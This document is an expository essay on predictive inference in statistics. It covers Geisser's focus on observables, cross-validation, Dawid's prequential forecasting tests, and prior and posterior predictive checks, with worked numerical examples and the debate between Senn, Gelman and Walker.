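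In the 2025 exchange, the statistician Arman Oganisian asked Matloff what to tell a doctor who wants the probability that a particular patient will relapse within a year. Matloff would report the percentage of similar people who relapse, and add that unknown factors might make this patient different. Oganisian said this answered a different question, because the doctor had asked about one patient, and a Bayesian can give a predictive probability for that patient based on earlier ones. The two figures will be nearly the same if there are many earlier patients, but with only ten, the Bayesian figure depends noticeably on the prior. Even then, the doctor will know in a year whether the patient relapsed.

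## Geisser's case for predicting observables, from 1971

Seymour Geisser believed that statisticians could restate most of their questions about parameters as questions about things they would eventually observe, such as whether a patient will relapse. He thought people would learn more from the answers to these new questions.

Geisser came to this view through medical research. At the US National Institutes of Health around 1960, he studied how to tell from measurements which of two groups a person belongs to. Fisher's standard method draws a boundary and puts everyone on the same side into the same group. A Bayesian calculation gives each person a separate probability of belonging to each group, which Geisser thought a much finer distinction. He presented the general idea at a conference in Waterloo, Canada, in 1970 and published it the next year. Shortly before his death he described its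 reception in an interview, which Christensen and Johnson (2007) published as *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*. He recalled that the British Bayesian I. J. Good mentioned hearing of a similar argument by de Finetti, but that interest otherwise "seemed to be passive".

### Artificial constructs

In his 1975 report, Geisser argued that statistics had wrongly put its emphasis on parameters. In his account, an experimenter brings a statistician data and an often vague question. The statistician chooses a convenient model and turns the question into one about the model's parameters, even when these are "completely artificial constructs". The experimenter then receives precise statements about things that often don't exist. Geisser also suspected that statisticians estimated parameters to protect their reputations, since nobody could prove their estimates wrong.

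This thesis is milder than it sounds because he defines parameters narrowly, leaving out the speed of light and a town's total income. If a survey reaches 1,000 of the town's 20,000 households, estimating the total means predicting the incomes of the other 19,000. Much of physics and survey sampling is therefore already prediction in his sense. His criticism applies to quantities such as the coin's θ or the variance of a normal distribution. In the interview he called parameters "artifacts of our minds", real only in the sense that a statistic may approach a limit as the number of observations goes to infinity. De Finetti had also objected to forecasting such limits.

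De Finetti based his view on a theory of what probability means, whereas Geisser relied on the practical point that people can check predictions. A statistician of any school could therefore agree with Geisser. He allowed exceptions where there were "compelling reasons".

### Three levels of structure

Geisser sorted prediction methods by how much they assume, and illustrated them with survival times. Suppose ten components lasted 50 months in total, and an engineer wants the probability that the next will last more than 10 months.

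What Geisser called a high structure includes both a model for the data and a prior. His model says that components fail at a constant rate μ per month, so that one survives past x months with probability e^(−μx). His prior for μ is a gamma distribution, proportional to

μ^(δ−1) e^(−γμ),

where δ and γ are numbers that the engineer must choose. After N lifetimes with total S, the posterior is proportional to μ^(N+δ−1) e^(−μ(S+γ)). Averaging e^(−μx) over it gives the probability that the next component survives past x months:

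[(S + γ)/(S + γ + x)]^(N+δ).

If δ and γ are both close to zero, which makes the prior very vague, the probability of surviving past 10 months is (50/60)¹⁰, or about 0.16. Estimating μ as 10/50 = 0.2 and putting that into the model instead gives e⁻², or about 0.135. The Bayesian figure is higher because it allows for μ being above or below 0.2, and a rate below 0.2 raises the chance of surviving past 10 months by more than a rate equally far above 0.2 lowers it. The relative gap is wider at 30 months, where the two probabilities are 0.0091 and 0.0025.

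The online notes *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026) accept that plugging in an estimate ignores the randomness of the data used to compute it, but say it is not at all obvious that the extra spread in the Bayesian distribution gets anything right. We can check this here using what Geisser called an intermediate structure, which has a model for the data but no prior.

This approach needs a pivot, a combination of past and future observations whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. Geisser's example uses N normal measurements with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their average and the next measurement has mean zero and variance 1 + 1/N, whatever the true mean is. The next measurement therefore falls within 1.96√(1 + 1/N) of the average in 95 per cent of repetitions. With 25 measurements, this prediction interval extends 2.00 on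 either side of the average. The usual confidence interval for the mean extends only 0.39 on either side and shrinks towards zero width as N grows, while the prediction interval never gets much narrower.

With the components, we can use the ratio of the next lifetime to the total of the first ten. This ratio exceeds c with probability (1 + c)⁻¹⁰, whatever the failure rate. A lifetime of 10 months is a fifth of the 50-month total, and (1.2)⁻¹⁰ is 0.16, the same probability that the vague prior gave. In repeated sets of eleven components, the eleventh lasts longer than a fifth of the others' total 16 per cent of the time, so the extra spread is right in this example and an estimate of 13.5 per cent every time would be too low.

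Like Neyman's coverage, such a figure describes the procedure, not these ten lifetimes, which is why Geisser later called frequentist prediction a dead end. He put predictive likelihood, which favoured heads on the coin's next toss by 2 to 1, at the same level. Hinkley (1979) proposed a general definition of it in *Predictive Likelihood*, hoping to remove some cases where frequentist methods give several different predictions.

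### Predicting data that are already in hand

Geisser developed predictive sample reuse for low-structure problems, where the statistician has neither a prior nor a model she trusts. Mervyn Stone was working on the same idea in London, and statisticians now call it cross-validation.

Suppose the engineer had guessed, before seeing any data, that a component would last 10 months. The ten observed lifetimes have a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 5. She decides to predict the next one by a weighted average of the two,

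w × 5 + (1 − w) × 10,

and has to choose w. She leaves out one of the ten lifetimes, predicts it from her guess and the mean of the other nine, and notes the squared error. She does this for each lifetime in turn and picks the w that makes the total error smallest. For a guess g and N observations with mean m and standard deviation s, the answer is

w = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1/(N − 1)), where t² = N(m − g)²/s².

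Here t² is 10 and w is 0.89, so she predicts 5.5 months. If t² is 1 or less, meaning the guess is within one standard error of the sample mean, the rule sets w to zero and she keeps her guess. With these data, she would have kept a guess of 6 months.

Geisser saw the weight w as only a convenient way of forming a prediction. Although w is unknown until calculated, he denied that it was a "platonic ideal" or had a true value. The same procedure can compare predictors from different sources, including Bayesian ones, by how well they predict the omitted data.

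The method assumes that the next component will resemble the earlier ones, so it fails if the factory changes its supplier. It also gives a single number with no estimate of its likely error. Geisser wrote in 1975 that attempts to extend it to intervals were not clearly satisfactory. Conformal prediction has since provided intervals with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data.

### A prior chosen by its predictions

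The Bayesian answer for the components still depends on a prior for μ, which nobody observes. Geisser kept this prior but wanted people to choose it by what it implies about lifetimes. Before any data, the gamma prior implies that a lifetime has mean γ/(δ − 1) and a variance of δ/(δ − 2) times the square of that mean. If the engineer expects a lifetime of 10 months with a standard deviation of 15, then δ/(δ − 2) must be 2.25, which gives δ = 3.6 and γ = 26. The prior then implies that a component survives past 10 months with probability 0.31, which she can check against her own opinion. After the ten observed lifetimes, this probability falls to 0.19.

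| Probability of surviving past | Estimate plugged in | Vague prior | Engineer's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.135 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| 20 months | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| 30 months | 0.0025 | 0.0091 | 0.0108 |

Working this way can also reveal a problem with the model. If she expects a mean of 10 months and a standard deviation of 8, no prior will fit. At any fixed failure rate, the standard deviation of an exponential lifetime equals its mean, and uncertainty about the rate can only make the standard deviation larger relative to the mean. Her opinion contradicts the exponential model, a conflict she might not have noticed by thinking about μ.

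For exponential lifetimes, a person's opinion about how long one component will last determines her whole prior for μ. Her probability that it survives past x is the average of e^(−μx) over the prior, and no two priors give the same averages for every x. Geisser found it more logical for a predictivist to start with these survival probabilities and work back to the prior. An opinion about a single observation seldom determines the whole prior, however. With the coin, for instance, an opinion about one toss fixes only the prior's mean.

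The vague prior does badly by Geisser's standard because, as δ and γ approach zero, it stops giving a proper distribution for a lifetime, so the engineer has nothing to compare with her opinion. The best reason to accept the 0.16 it gives is the frequency calculation, which needs no prior.

### Dawid's prequential principle

Philip Dawid heard de Finetti lecture in London, at Lindley's invitation, and came to think that statisticians should only be making predictions. He explains in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) that he thought this because nobody ever learns whether an inference about an unknown mean was right. He also recalls Lindley's advice to concentrate on the Roman letters, which stand for data, instead of the Greek ones, which stand for parameters.

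Dawid's interest in testing forecasts grew out of regular meetings between statisticians and doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. He then found that meteorologists had been doing it sensibly for years. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces one of his examples, 2,820 forecasts that a Chicago weather forecaster made between 1972 and 1976. One assesses such a record by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and checking, for example, whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the occasions when the forecaster said 30 per cent. The Chicago forecaster did very well on this test, which requires no model of the weather.

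In 1984 Dawid built a general approach on this practice and called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Its main principle, according to *Prequential probability* (2009), is that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy behind the forecasts. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) adds that the test should ignore outcomes that might have happened but did not. Significance tests break this rule, as in the example of three successes in twelve trials.

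Suppose two people forecast every toss of a coin. Ann always gives heads a probability of one half, and Ben uses Laplace's rule of succession. Each person's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred. If there are seven heads in ten tosses, Ann scores 1/1024 and Ben 1/1320, whatever the order, so Ann is slightly ahead. If there are 70 heads in 100 tosses, Ben's score is 427 times Ann's. A gambler who started with one dollar and used Ben's forecasts to bet at Ann's odds would then have $427. *Prequential probability* proves that testing forecasts by such betting is equivalent to checking whether an event of very small probability occurs.

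Ben's 1/1320 is also the probability that a uniform prior gave to that exact sequence before the first toss. The comparison therefore tests a Bayesian's prior and model together, using only observables. It resembles cross-validation, but *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that the prequential approach never uses later data to predict earlier data and predicts each outcome only once.

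A good record is limited evidence. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts 30 per cent every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will be of little use. Multiplying the probabilities, as with Ann and Ben, does reward a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) adds that good calibration does not guarantee that the forecasts fit together into one coherent set of probabilities.

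### Differences and slopes

Billheimer's *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility* applied the argument in 2019 to results that other scientists cannot repeat. It proposes that researchers predict what a future experiment will observe, instead of reporting differences between hypothetical parameters. Suppose a treatment raises the average test score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference would typically be about seven standard errors from zero, and a researcher would report it with great confidence. Yet if the scores are normally distributed, the probability that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated one is only 0.53. That figure is easy to understand, and another laboratory can test it by comparing new pairs of treated and untreated people.

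Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Comment*, asked what the parameters of a regression mean. A regression predicts an outcome from other variables, and its slopes measure how much the prediction changes with each variable. If the true relationship is not a straight line, it is unclear what a slope describes. They suggested that predictive quantities might be better targets.

Tibshirani (2018) described one such quantity in *LOCO*, short for "leave one covariate out". To measure how much a variable matters, the analyst fits any prediction method to half the data, once with the variable and once without it. She then uses the other half to estimate how much the typical error grows when the variable is missing. In a simulated example with 500 variables, five of which affected the outcome, a standard method selected 21, including all five. The LOCO intervals then showed how much each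 of the 21 improved the predictions.

This does not quite satisfy Geisser's demand, because the target is the median increase in error over an infinite population, which is unobservable. Tibshirani also gave a purely predictive version, an interval for the observable increase in error on the next case.

Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations*, replied that slopes keep a meaning when the model is wrong. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, with more weight on pairs that are further apart. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), the pairwise slopes are 1, 3 and 2, with weights 1, 1 and 4, so the fitted slope is 2. For a finite population this slope is a function of observables, so Geisser could have accepted it as something to predict.

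They also objected that a variable's importance has no absolute meaning, since it depends on which other variables are in the model. If two thermometers hang side by side, leaving out either one barely worsens the predictions, so both seem unimportant even when temperature determines the result. A measure of predictive value can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what matters and why.

### A constant that serves many experiments

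Newton's gravitational constant, G, is a harder case for the observables-only view. Two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with force Gm₁m₂/r². Physicists can estimate G from the pull between metal balls in a laboratory. They can use it to calculate the mass of the Earth from the rate at which objects fall, or to predict how far a mountain of known density will pull a plumb line aside. These experiments have little in common except G, so it is hard to see how the predictions for any one of them could define G.

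A predictivist can answer that G describes how the results of different experiments bear on one another. Suppose two laboratories will measure the same constant, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and a physicist's prior for the constant has a standard deviation of 10. Before any measurement, her prediction for the second laboratory's result has a standard deviation of about 10. Once she has the first result, that standard deviation falls to 1.4. She could state both figures, and the correlation of 0.99 between the two results, without mentioning the constant.

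This works for two laboratories, but for G she would need to state how the results of every possible experiment depend on each other, including those nobody has thought of. In practice she can only do this by starting from G and Newton's law. So a parameter can be necessary for prediction even if all the final conclusions are about observables. Andrew Gelman made a similar point in his reply to *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction*. He wrote that even someone who cares only about prediction has reason to care about parameters, because they can "generalize to new settings" in a way that purely descriptive predictions cannot.

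Geisser could have avoided the objection by treating G like the speed of light, as something that physicists can potentially observe. But then it is unclear why the coin's θ is different. We can measure θ to within about 0.03 with a thousand tosses, and we could call that an observation subject to error. Another reply to the 2024 post noted that most measurements rest on theories whose assumptions often cannot be verified by observation.

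According to Vovk and Shafer, Dawid instead distinguishes extrinsic parameters, which have a meaning outside the model and can appear in many models, from intrinsic ones, which only describe a distribution. The speed of light is extrinsic, and a variance is usually intrinsic. He admits that people disagree about the bias of a coin, which many statisticians consider a real property of the coin but de Finetti did not. He also says that extrinsic parameters have played no important role in his own work, though they may still matter. His distinction explains the case of G better than Geisser's does, because it depends on how widely a quantity applies rather than on whether anyone can observe it.

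*Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) extends the observables-only view into philosophy. It argues that Bayesian prediction, because it averages over many models, supports phenomenalism, the doctrine that unobservable things such as electrons are only useful instruments for dealing with what we observe. The paper concedes that philosophers of science have largely abandoned this doctrine, and that evidence can favour one theory so strongly that scientists stop doubting the things it describes, as happened with atoms. A predictivist can believe in electrons and still want statisticians to report predictions.

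### Causes and explanations

*Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction* claimed that every aim of inferential statistics can be described as a prediction, and asked readers for a counterexample. Several readers proposed physical quantities. One described a laboratory that dilutes a solution ten-thousandfold and counts the colonies that grow on a plate to estimate how many bacteria there were at the start. If 37 colonies grow, the estimate is 370,000. By Geisser's definition, this estimate is a prediction because someone could have counted the original bacteria.

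Another reader joked that determining the mass of Saturn is just predicting what its mass will turn out to be when we know it more precisely. If "prediction" covers any answer we don't yet have, then all inference is already prediction, and saying so gives statisticians no reason to change what they do. Geisser's thesis avoids this problem because it rules out some conclusions, such as a final statement about the coin's θ.

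Causal questions are a better test. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 50 per cent without it. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug to the next patient needs a prediction for each choice. The trial supplies both, and she can check the one for the choice she makes. Gelman credited the statistician Donald Rubin with the related idea that causal inference is a missing-data problem, in which each patient's outcome under the other treatment is missing.

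But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the trial cannot show how many patients recover only because of the drug. It could be 10 per cent, if the drug never prevents a recovery, or as many as 50 per cent, if it helps half the patients and harms 40 per cent. If a court asks whether the drug caused a treated patient's recovery, the probability that it did could therefore be anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6, and repeating the trial would not narrow the range. One reader of the post, who otherwise liked its view, could not see how to describe such questions of attribution as predictions. They are a counterexample to the claim that everything is prediction. They are not an argument for estimating parameters instead, though, because knowing both recovery rates exactly would leave the court just as uncertain.

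Explanation raises a similar problem. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun predict the pole's height, but they do not explain why anyone built it that high. The post had claimed only that there may be no explanation without prediction. Other readers mentioned ranking chess players by their strength over the past year, or estimating the hidden states of a system from noisy signals. Both can be turned into predictions, but the readers thought this unnatural. Gelman preferred to say that everything is missing data, because the phrase also covers things that nobody will ever observe. Parameters then count as missing data too, which removes Geisser's distinction between parameters and observables.

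Geisser thought that science changes when its predictions fail. In the interview, Christensen suggested that what people take for understanding helps them develop models, and that the real test of a model is whether it predicts correctly. Geisser replied, "You said it better than I did." But predictions can only test models that someone has already thought of, and scientists often find new ones by asking why the old predictions failed.

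## Judging priors by what they predict, from 1980

Many working Bayesians accept part of Geisser's case. They keep parameters, give them priors and report posteriors, but they judge a prior by what it implies about observable data. If the implications are absurd, they change the prior. The British statistician George Box set out a theory for judging priors this way in 1980, and computer simulation later made it easy to apply.

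### A prior that only looks vague

Statisticians often model a probability p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which suit regression because they can take any value. Log-odds are 0 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is 99 per cent and −4.6 when p is 1 per cent. A statistician who knows little about a new drug might give the log-odds of a response a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, which is wide enough to seem not to favour any particular value.

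A chance below 1 or above 99 per cent corresponds to log-odds more than 4.6 from zero, a distance of only 0.46 standard deviations. A normal quantity lies at least that far from its mean with probability 0.65. So before seeing any patients, she is about 65 per cent sure that the drug almost never works or almost always does. A standard deviation of 1.5 spreads the chances far more evenly.

| Chance of a response | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Uniform prior on the chance |
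|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% or above 99% | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 10%, or 90% to 99% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With the wider prior, the probability that ten patients will all respond or all fail to respond is 0.78, compared with 0.14 with the narrower one. Wide priors cause more trouble in regression, because the uncertainties add up. If the log-odds are the sum of a constant and five effects, each with a standard deviation of 10, the prior puts about 85 per cent of its probability on chances below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

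How much harm this does depends on the data. If seven patients in ten respond, the probability that the next one will is 0.70 with the wider prior and 0.67 with the narrower. If all ten respond, the probabilities are 0.990 and 0.893, or about one failure in a hundred patients compared with one in nine. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) make a similar point in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, where they say that in 75 trials almost any prior will do if 40 succeed, but the prior must be chosen with great care if all 75 do.

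### Weakly informative priors

The normal prior with standard deviation 1.5 is weakly informative. It keeps estimates away from absurd values by using general knowledge, here that few treatments work almost always or almost never, but it leaves out much of what an expert on this drug would know. Jeffreys's prior and the reference priors are instead designed to add as little as possible to the data.

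Gelman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But the proportion of girls at birth is very close to 48.5 per cent across populations, and groups such as younger and older mothers differ by around half a point or less. The conclusion drawn from the survey depends almost entirely on whether the prior includes this information about births.

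| Prior for the true difference | Posterior mean, in percentage points | Probability that the difference is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 0.99 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 | 0.53 |

The flat prior gives a difference of 20 points the same plausibility as one of a tenth of a point, so it is less neutral than it looks. The other two priors are based on birth records rather than chosen automatically. A frequentist can use the same records to reach the same conclusion. With a standard error of 3.3 points, only estimates above about 6.5 points are statistically significant, and no real difference is close to that large.

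People disagree about how weak a prior should be. A reader of Gelman's blog proposed a normal prior for the length of his car, with mean 13 feet and standard deviation 7. He knew the car was longer than he was and fitted in his 20-foot garage, and he argued that any prior would work if its high-probability region contained the true length. Another reader objected that this prior puts about 30 per cent of its probability on lengths the owner knows are impossible. This second reader said some climate researchers had done the same on a larger scale. They started with a broad prior that made catastrophe likely, added weak data, and then reported that the data showed a high chance of disaster.

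*Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) reflects current advice. It suggests weakly informative priors, scaled to plausible effects, when analysts have little substantive information. It does not recommend noninformative priors in general, and it advises trying reasonable alternatives.

### Asking experts about outcomes

If an expert knows more, a statistician can try to turn that knowledge into a prior. *elicito* (2025), which describes a software package for doing this, distinguishes two methods. In structural elicitation, the statistician asks the expert about the parameters themselves. In predictive elicitation, the statistician asks about outcomes and works back to the prior, as Geisser's engineer did with component lifetimes.

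Poirier describes a predictive method that Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan proposed in 1983. The expert states the most probable number of successes in a series of trials and how much less probable the neighbouring numbers are. Suppose she thinks three responders among ten patients most probable, with two responders 15/16 as probable as three, and four 7/8 as probable. For a Beta(a,b) prior, the predictive probabilities satisfy

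P(3)/P(2) = 8(a + 2)/(3(b + 7))

P(4)/P(3) = 7(a + 3)/(4(b + 6)).

Setting these equal to 16/15 and 7/8 gives a = 4 and b = 8. In the posterior mean, this prior has as much weight as 12 patients. If she had said 9/10 instead of 15/16, the prior would have been Beta(5.5, 11), which has the weight of 16.5 patients. Few experts can judge probabilities that finely. The formula, not her two answers, also sets the relative probabilities of the eight other possible counts, so the shape of the prior is still partly a convention.

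Questions about outcomes are more useful in regression, because hardly anyone has opinions about regression coefficients. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, develop a method from 1996 in which an expert estimates the chance of a response at a few chosen doses and the statistician treats each estimate as an imaginary experiment. In their example, the expert's opinion about a placebo counts as one response in ten patients, and her opinion about a 4 mg dose counts as three in ten. The corresponding log-odds are −2.20 and −0.85. If log-odds rise linearly with dose, the line starts at −2.20 and climbs by about 0.34 per milligram. The statistician then adds the twenty imaginary patients to the real ones.

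Polson and Sokolov tried this on simulated trials with 300 patients each. The intervals were 3 to 6 per cent narrower than with a flat prior, and the estimates moved by at most 0.3 percentage points. Both analyses put the placebo response at nearly 16 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent, because the simulated responses did not follow the straight line that the model assumed. The expert's opinion about the placebo was exactly right, but it did not correct this error. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but usually do not correct a wrong model.

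Other recent tools let people see what their priors imply. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes software in which an analyst builds an imaginary dataset, for example of people's incomes and education. The program derives priors from the dataset, draws ten sets of parameters from them, and uses each set to simulate the incomes of 100 people. If some incomes are negative, or far above anything in the analyst's histogram, she revises the dataset and tries again. *bayprior* (2026) describes a package that turns an expected response rate of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.10, into a Beta(7.6, 14.1) prior. An expert can check this prior by asking whether she expects about 7 responders among the next 20 patients, give or take 3.

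The way people are asked also affects how accurate their answers are. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment in which people drew a whole distribution on a graphical display. Averages and other statistics calculated from the drawings were more accurate than those people gave when asked for them directly.

### Box's prior predictive check

The methods so far compare a prior with someone's opinions. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, compared it with the data. The joint distribution of the data y and the parameter θ has two factors,

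p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) p(y), where p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Box used the first factor, the posterior, to estimate the parameter. He used the second, the prior predictive distribution, to criticize the model and prior together, by calculating the probability, before the data, of a result at least as improbable as the one that occurred. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) argued that science needs both kinds of inference, estimation and criticism.

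Suppose a statistician gives a coin's log-odds the prior with standard deviation 10, and the coin then lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Under that prior, 50 is the least probable number of heads, with probability 0.0016, so the most ordinary result for a coin counts strongly against her assumptions. A uniform prior on the chance of heads can never fail this check, because it makes every number of heads equally probable.

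The check is more useful against priors that are confident and wrong. The US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) recommends it in response to the worry that someone could choose a prior that guarantees a system's acceptance. Suppose a system must work at least 90 per cent of the time, and its supporters start with a Beta(95,5) prior. The system then works in only six of ten trials. The posterior mean is still 0.918, so the system passes by that standard. But under the prior, the probability of six or fewer successes was only 0.002, which should make the buyer suspicious.

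A failed check does not show which assumption is wrong. If the prior for the difference in the percentage of daughters has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the probability of a survey estimate at least 8 points from zero is about 0.017. A statistician who followed the check mechanically would abandon a prior supported by long records of births. The survey result is more likely to be a fluke, especially since the researcher could have compared the attractiveness groups in several ways.

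### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If y is the real dataset and y′ a simulated one of the same size, then y′ has the distribution

p(y′ | y) = ∫ p(y′ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

The statistician chooses some feature T of the data and finds how often T(y′), computed from simulated data y′, is more extreme than T(y). Suppose, as in de Finetti's alternating trials, that ten tosses give heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. With a uniform prior, the posterior for θ is Beta(6,6), as it would be for any other order of five heads and five tails, so it doesn't reveal the pattern. But the real data switch between heads and tails nine times, and simulated data do so with a probability of only 0.0014. This casts doubt on the model of independent tosses, whatever the prior for θ.

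These checks use the data twice, to fit the model and to test it, which can make them too lenient. Suppose someone takes one measurement with a normal error and uses a flat prior. The simulated measurements then centre on the real one, so half of them exceed it whatever its value. An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level would reject a true model 5 per cent of the time, but this check would never reject any model. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised the question of calibration with Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Gelman replied that this proportion is the probability of more extreme data under the fitted model, and that he preferred to compare graphs in any case. His reply is fair if the aim is to find out how a model fails, but it doesn't establish how often the check will miss a failure.

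*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes such comparisons in a study of American voters. Gelman and his colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, though some states leaned more Republican than others. Graphs of the survey data showed that the assumption about income was wrong. They then let the effect vary by state, and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

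One can describe this change as a new model or a new prior. Assuming the same effect in every state amounts to a prior that gives zero probability to differences between states. With fifty states, the data can show that this prior is wrong.

### Senn and Gelman on coherent subjectivists

The British statistician Stephen Senn argued in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (2011) that the full subjective approach "seems to be impossible to follow". He objected to the claim that its perfection in theory means everyone should use it in practice, not to its use as one practical tool among others.

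Senn proposed two tests for anyone who claims to be a subjectivist. The first is whether she can combine the results of several trials when there is only one trial. Data from one trial can't show how much a treatment's effect varies between trials, so she must supply that from her own beliefs. The second is whether any possible data could make her want to change her prior, rather than just update it by Bayes's theorem. If so, the prior was already wrong, even for data that wouldn't have made her want to change it. Senn concluded that under de Finetti's theory, a subjectivist may not check her model or start over with a new one.

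To show how few people pass this test, Senn used a 2005 paper as an example. The paper praised the philosophical advantages of Bayesian methods and compared thirteen priors for the variation between trials. Senn argued that none of these priors could be what the paper's authors believed. All thirteen were independent of the size of the treatment's effect, although a large effect makes large variation more likely.

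Senn also asked, much as Gelman's imaginary critic did, why a statistician trusts a client to state a prior but not a posterior.

Gelman agreed that de Finetti's approach is impossible, but he complained that Senn had overlooked Bayesians who do not follow it: "De Finetti is no longer around, but we are!" For Gelman, a prior is an approximate summary of scientific knowledge, no more exact than the assumption that a relationship is a straight line. A reader objected that people can have sensible priors and still need Bayes's theorem because they are bad at arithmetic. Gelman answered that nobody could look at a whole dataset and write down a posterior, and that it is just as silly to expect an exact prior, except in special cases such as coin tossing. The reader was partly right, since a doctor may know that about one placebo patient in ten responds without being able to work through 300 records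 in her head. But her estimate is rough, and Gelman's approach requires only a rough prior.

### Is a revised prior still a prior?

In *Bayesian nonparametric methods* (2010), the statistician Stephen Walker objected that a prior chosen after seeing the data is not a prior belief. He argued that a posterior means something only if it combines the data with beliefs held without them, and he called posteriors "meaningless" if their priors were selected by checking them against the data. He thought someone who doubts her model should instead enlarge the prior beforehand until it covers everything she considers possible, including distributions of any shape. His advice to anyone unwilling to specify all her uncertainty in advance was "do not be a Bayesian". He thought Box's generation had an excuse, because they could not calculate with such large priors.

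The objection does not apply to much of the practice in this section. Someone who rejects a standard deviation of 10 because of what it implies about ten patients has used no data. I. J. Good recommended going further, by imagining every possible result beforehand and choosing a prior that would be acceptable in each case. But *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015), a post on Deborah Mayo's blog, reports that because this would be so hard, Good also allowed changes after seeing the actual results. Even Lindley said he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior.

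Gelman and Shalizi deny that a prior someone revises after seeing the data was ever a belief. Most statisticians think their models are false, so their real degree of belief that any parameter value in the model is exactly right is zero. Gelman and Shalizi compare the prior to the penalties that other statisticians add to an estimate to make it more stable. It is an assumption, and like any other assumption it can fail a test. They also doubt that anyone could write down Walker's all-inclusive prior. Subhashis Ghosal supports them in a chapter of the same book, writing that statisticians generally choose such priors for tractability, convenience and good frequentist behaviour. Walker himself wants the posterior to settle on the truth as data accumulate, and says that a prior which prevents this was badly set, even if it represents someone's beliefs correctly.

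This defence has the same drawback as treating a default prior as a convention, since the posterior is then nobody's belief. In *Does statistics have an ontology?*, Mayo finds it hard to understand what "testing" a prior means unless its users explain what the prior represents. Gelman and Shalizi can answer that they are testing the joint predictions of the prior and the model. That clarifies the test, but it does not settle what the posterior probability of an unobservable θ means.

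Senn raised a further difficulty, which arises even when a prior passes its check. Suppose a statistician uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but would switch to a standard deviation of 10 if the data looked odd. A measurement with standard error 1 comes out at 2, which is not odd enough to make her switch, so she reports an estimate of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.71. But her willingness to switch shows that she was never certain of her prior. Her report is too confident because it leaves out that doubt; if she had given the wider prior a probability of 0.2 from the start, the estimate would have been 1.08 and the standard deviation 0.79.

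Including both priors from the start is Walker's remedy on a small scale, and it works when the analyst can list the alternatives. When she can't, she can use half the data to revise the prior and the other half for the final analysis. The revised prior then precedes the data that update it, but the final analysis has less data. Neither remedy is available to someone who changes a prior because she dislikes the answer. David Cox saw nothing inconsistent in changing a prior in light of the data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible afterwards.

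One can test a prior without revising it. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* disputes the view of Gelman and the statistician Christian Hennig that data cannot falsify a subjective prior. When Ann and Ben forecast the same tosses, for instance, the results favoured one of them, though neither changed their prior.

### Sharing a likelihood but not a prior

Gelman, in *The Anti-Bayesian Moment and Its Passing*, complains that critics object to the prior but accept the likelihood, which is the larger assumption. Poirier's reading of de Finetti gives the critics a partial excuse. If several people regard a series of tosses as exchangeable, they must all use the likelihood θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ for s heads in n tosses, but their priors can differ. For example, one may give three heads in a row a probability of 1/4 and another 5/16. Poirier describes them as looking at the world through a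 common window while agreeing to disagree about their priors.

People can agree that the order of coin tosses doesn't matter more easily than they can agree on a probability for every run of heads. Further agreement about observables can also narrow the differences between their priors. If everyone thinks the probability of heads on the next toss should be a linear function of the number of heads so far, each person's prior must be a beta distribution, and they can disagree only about its two parameters. There is less reason to accept the likelihood more readily than the prior outside coin tossing, where most scientists adopt a normal likelihood by habit, much as others adopt a uniform prior.

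## Inference without priors since the 1990s

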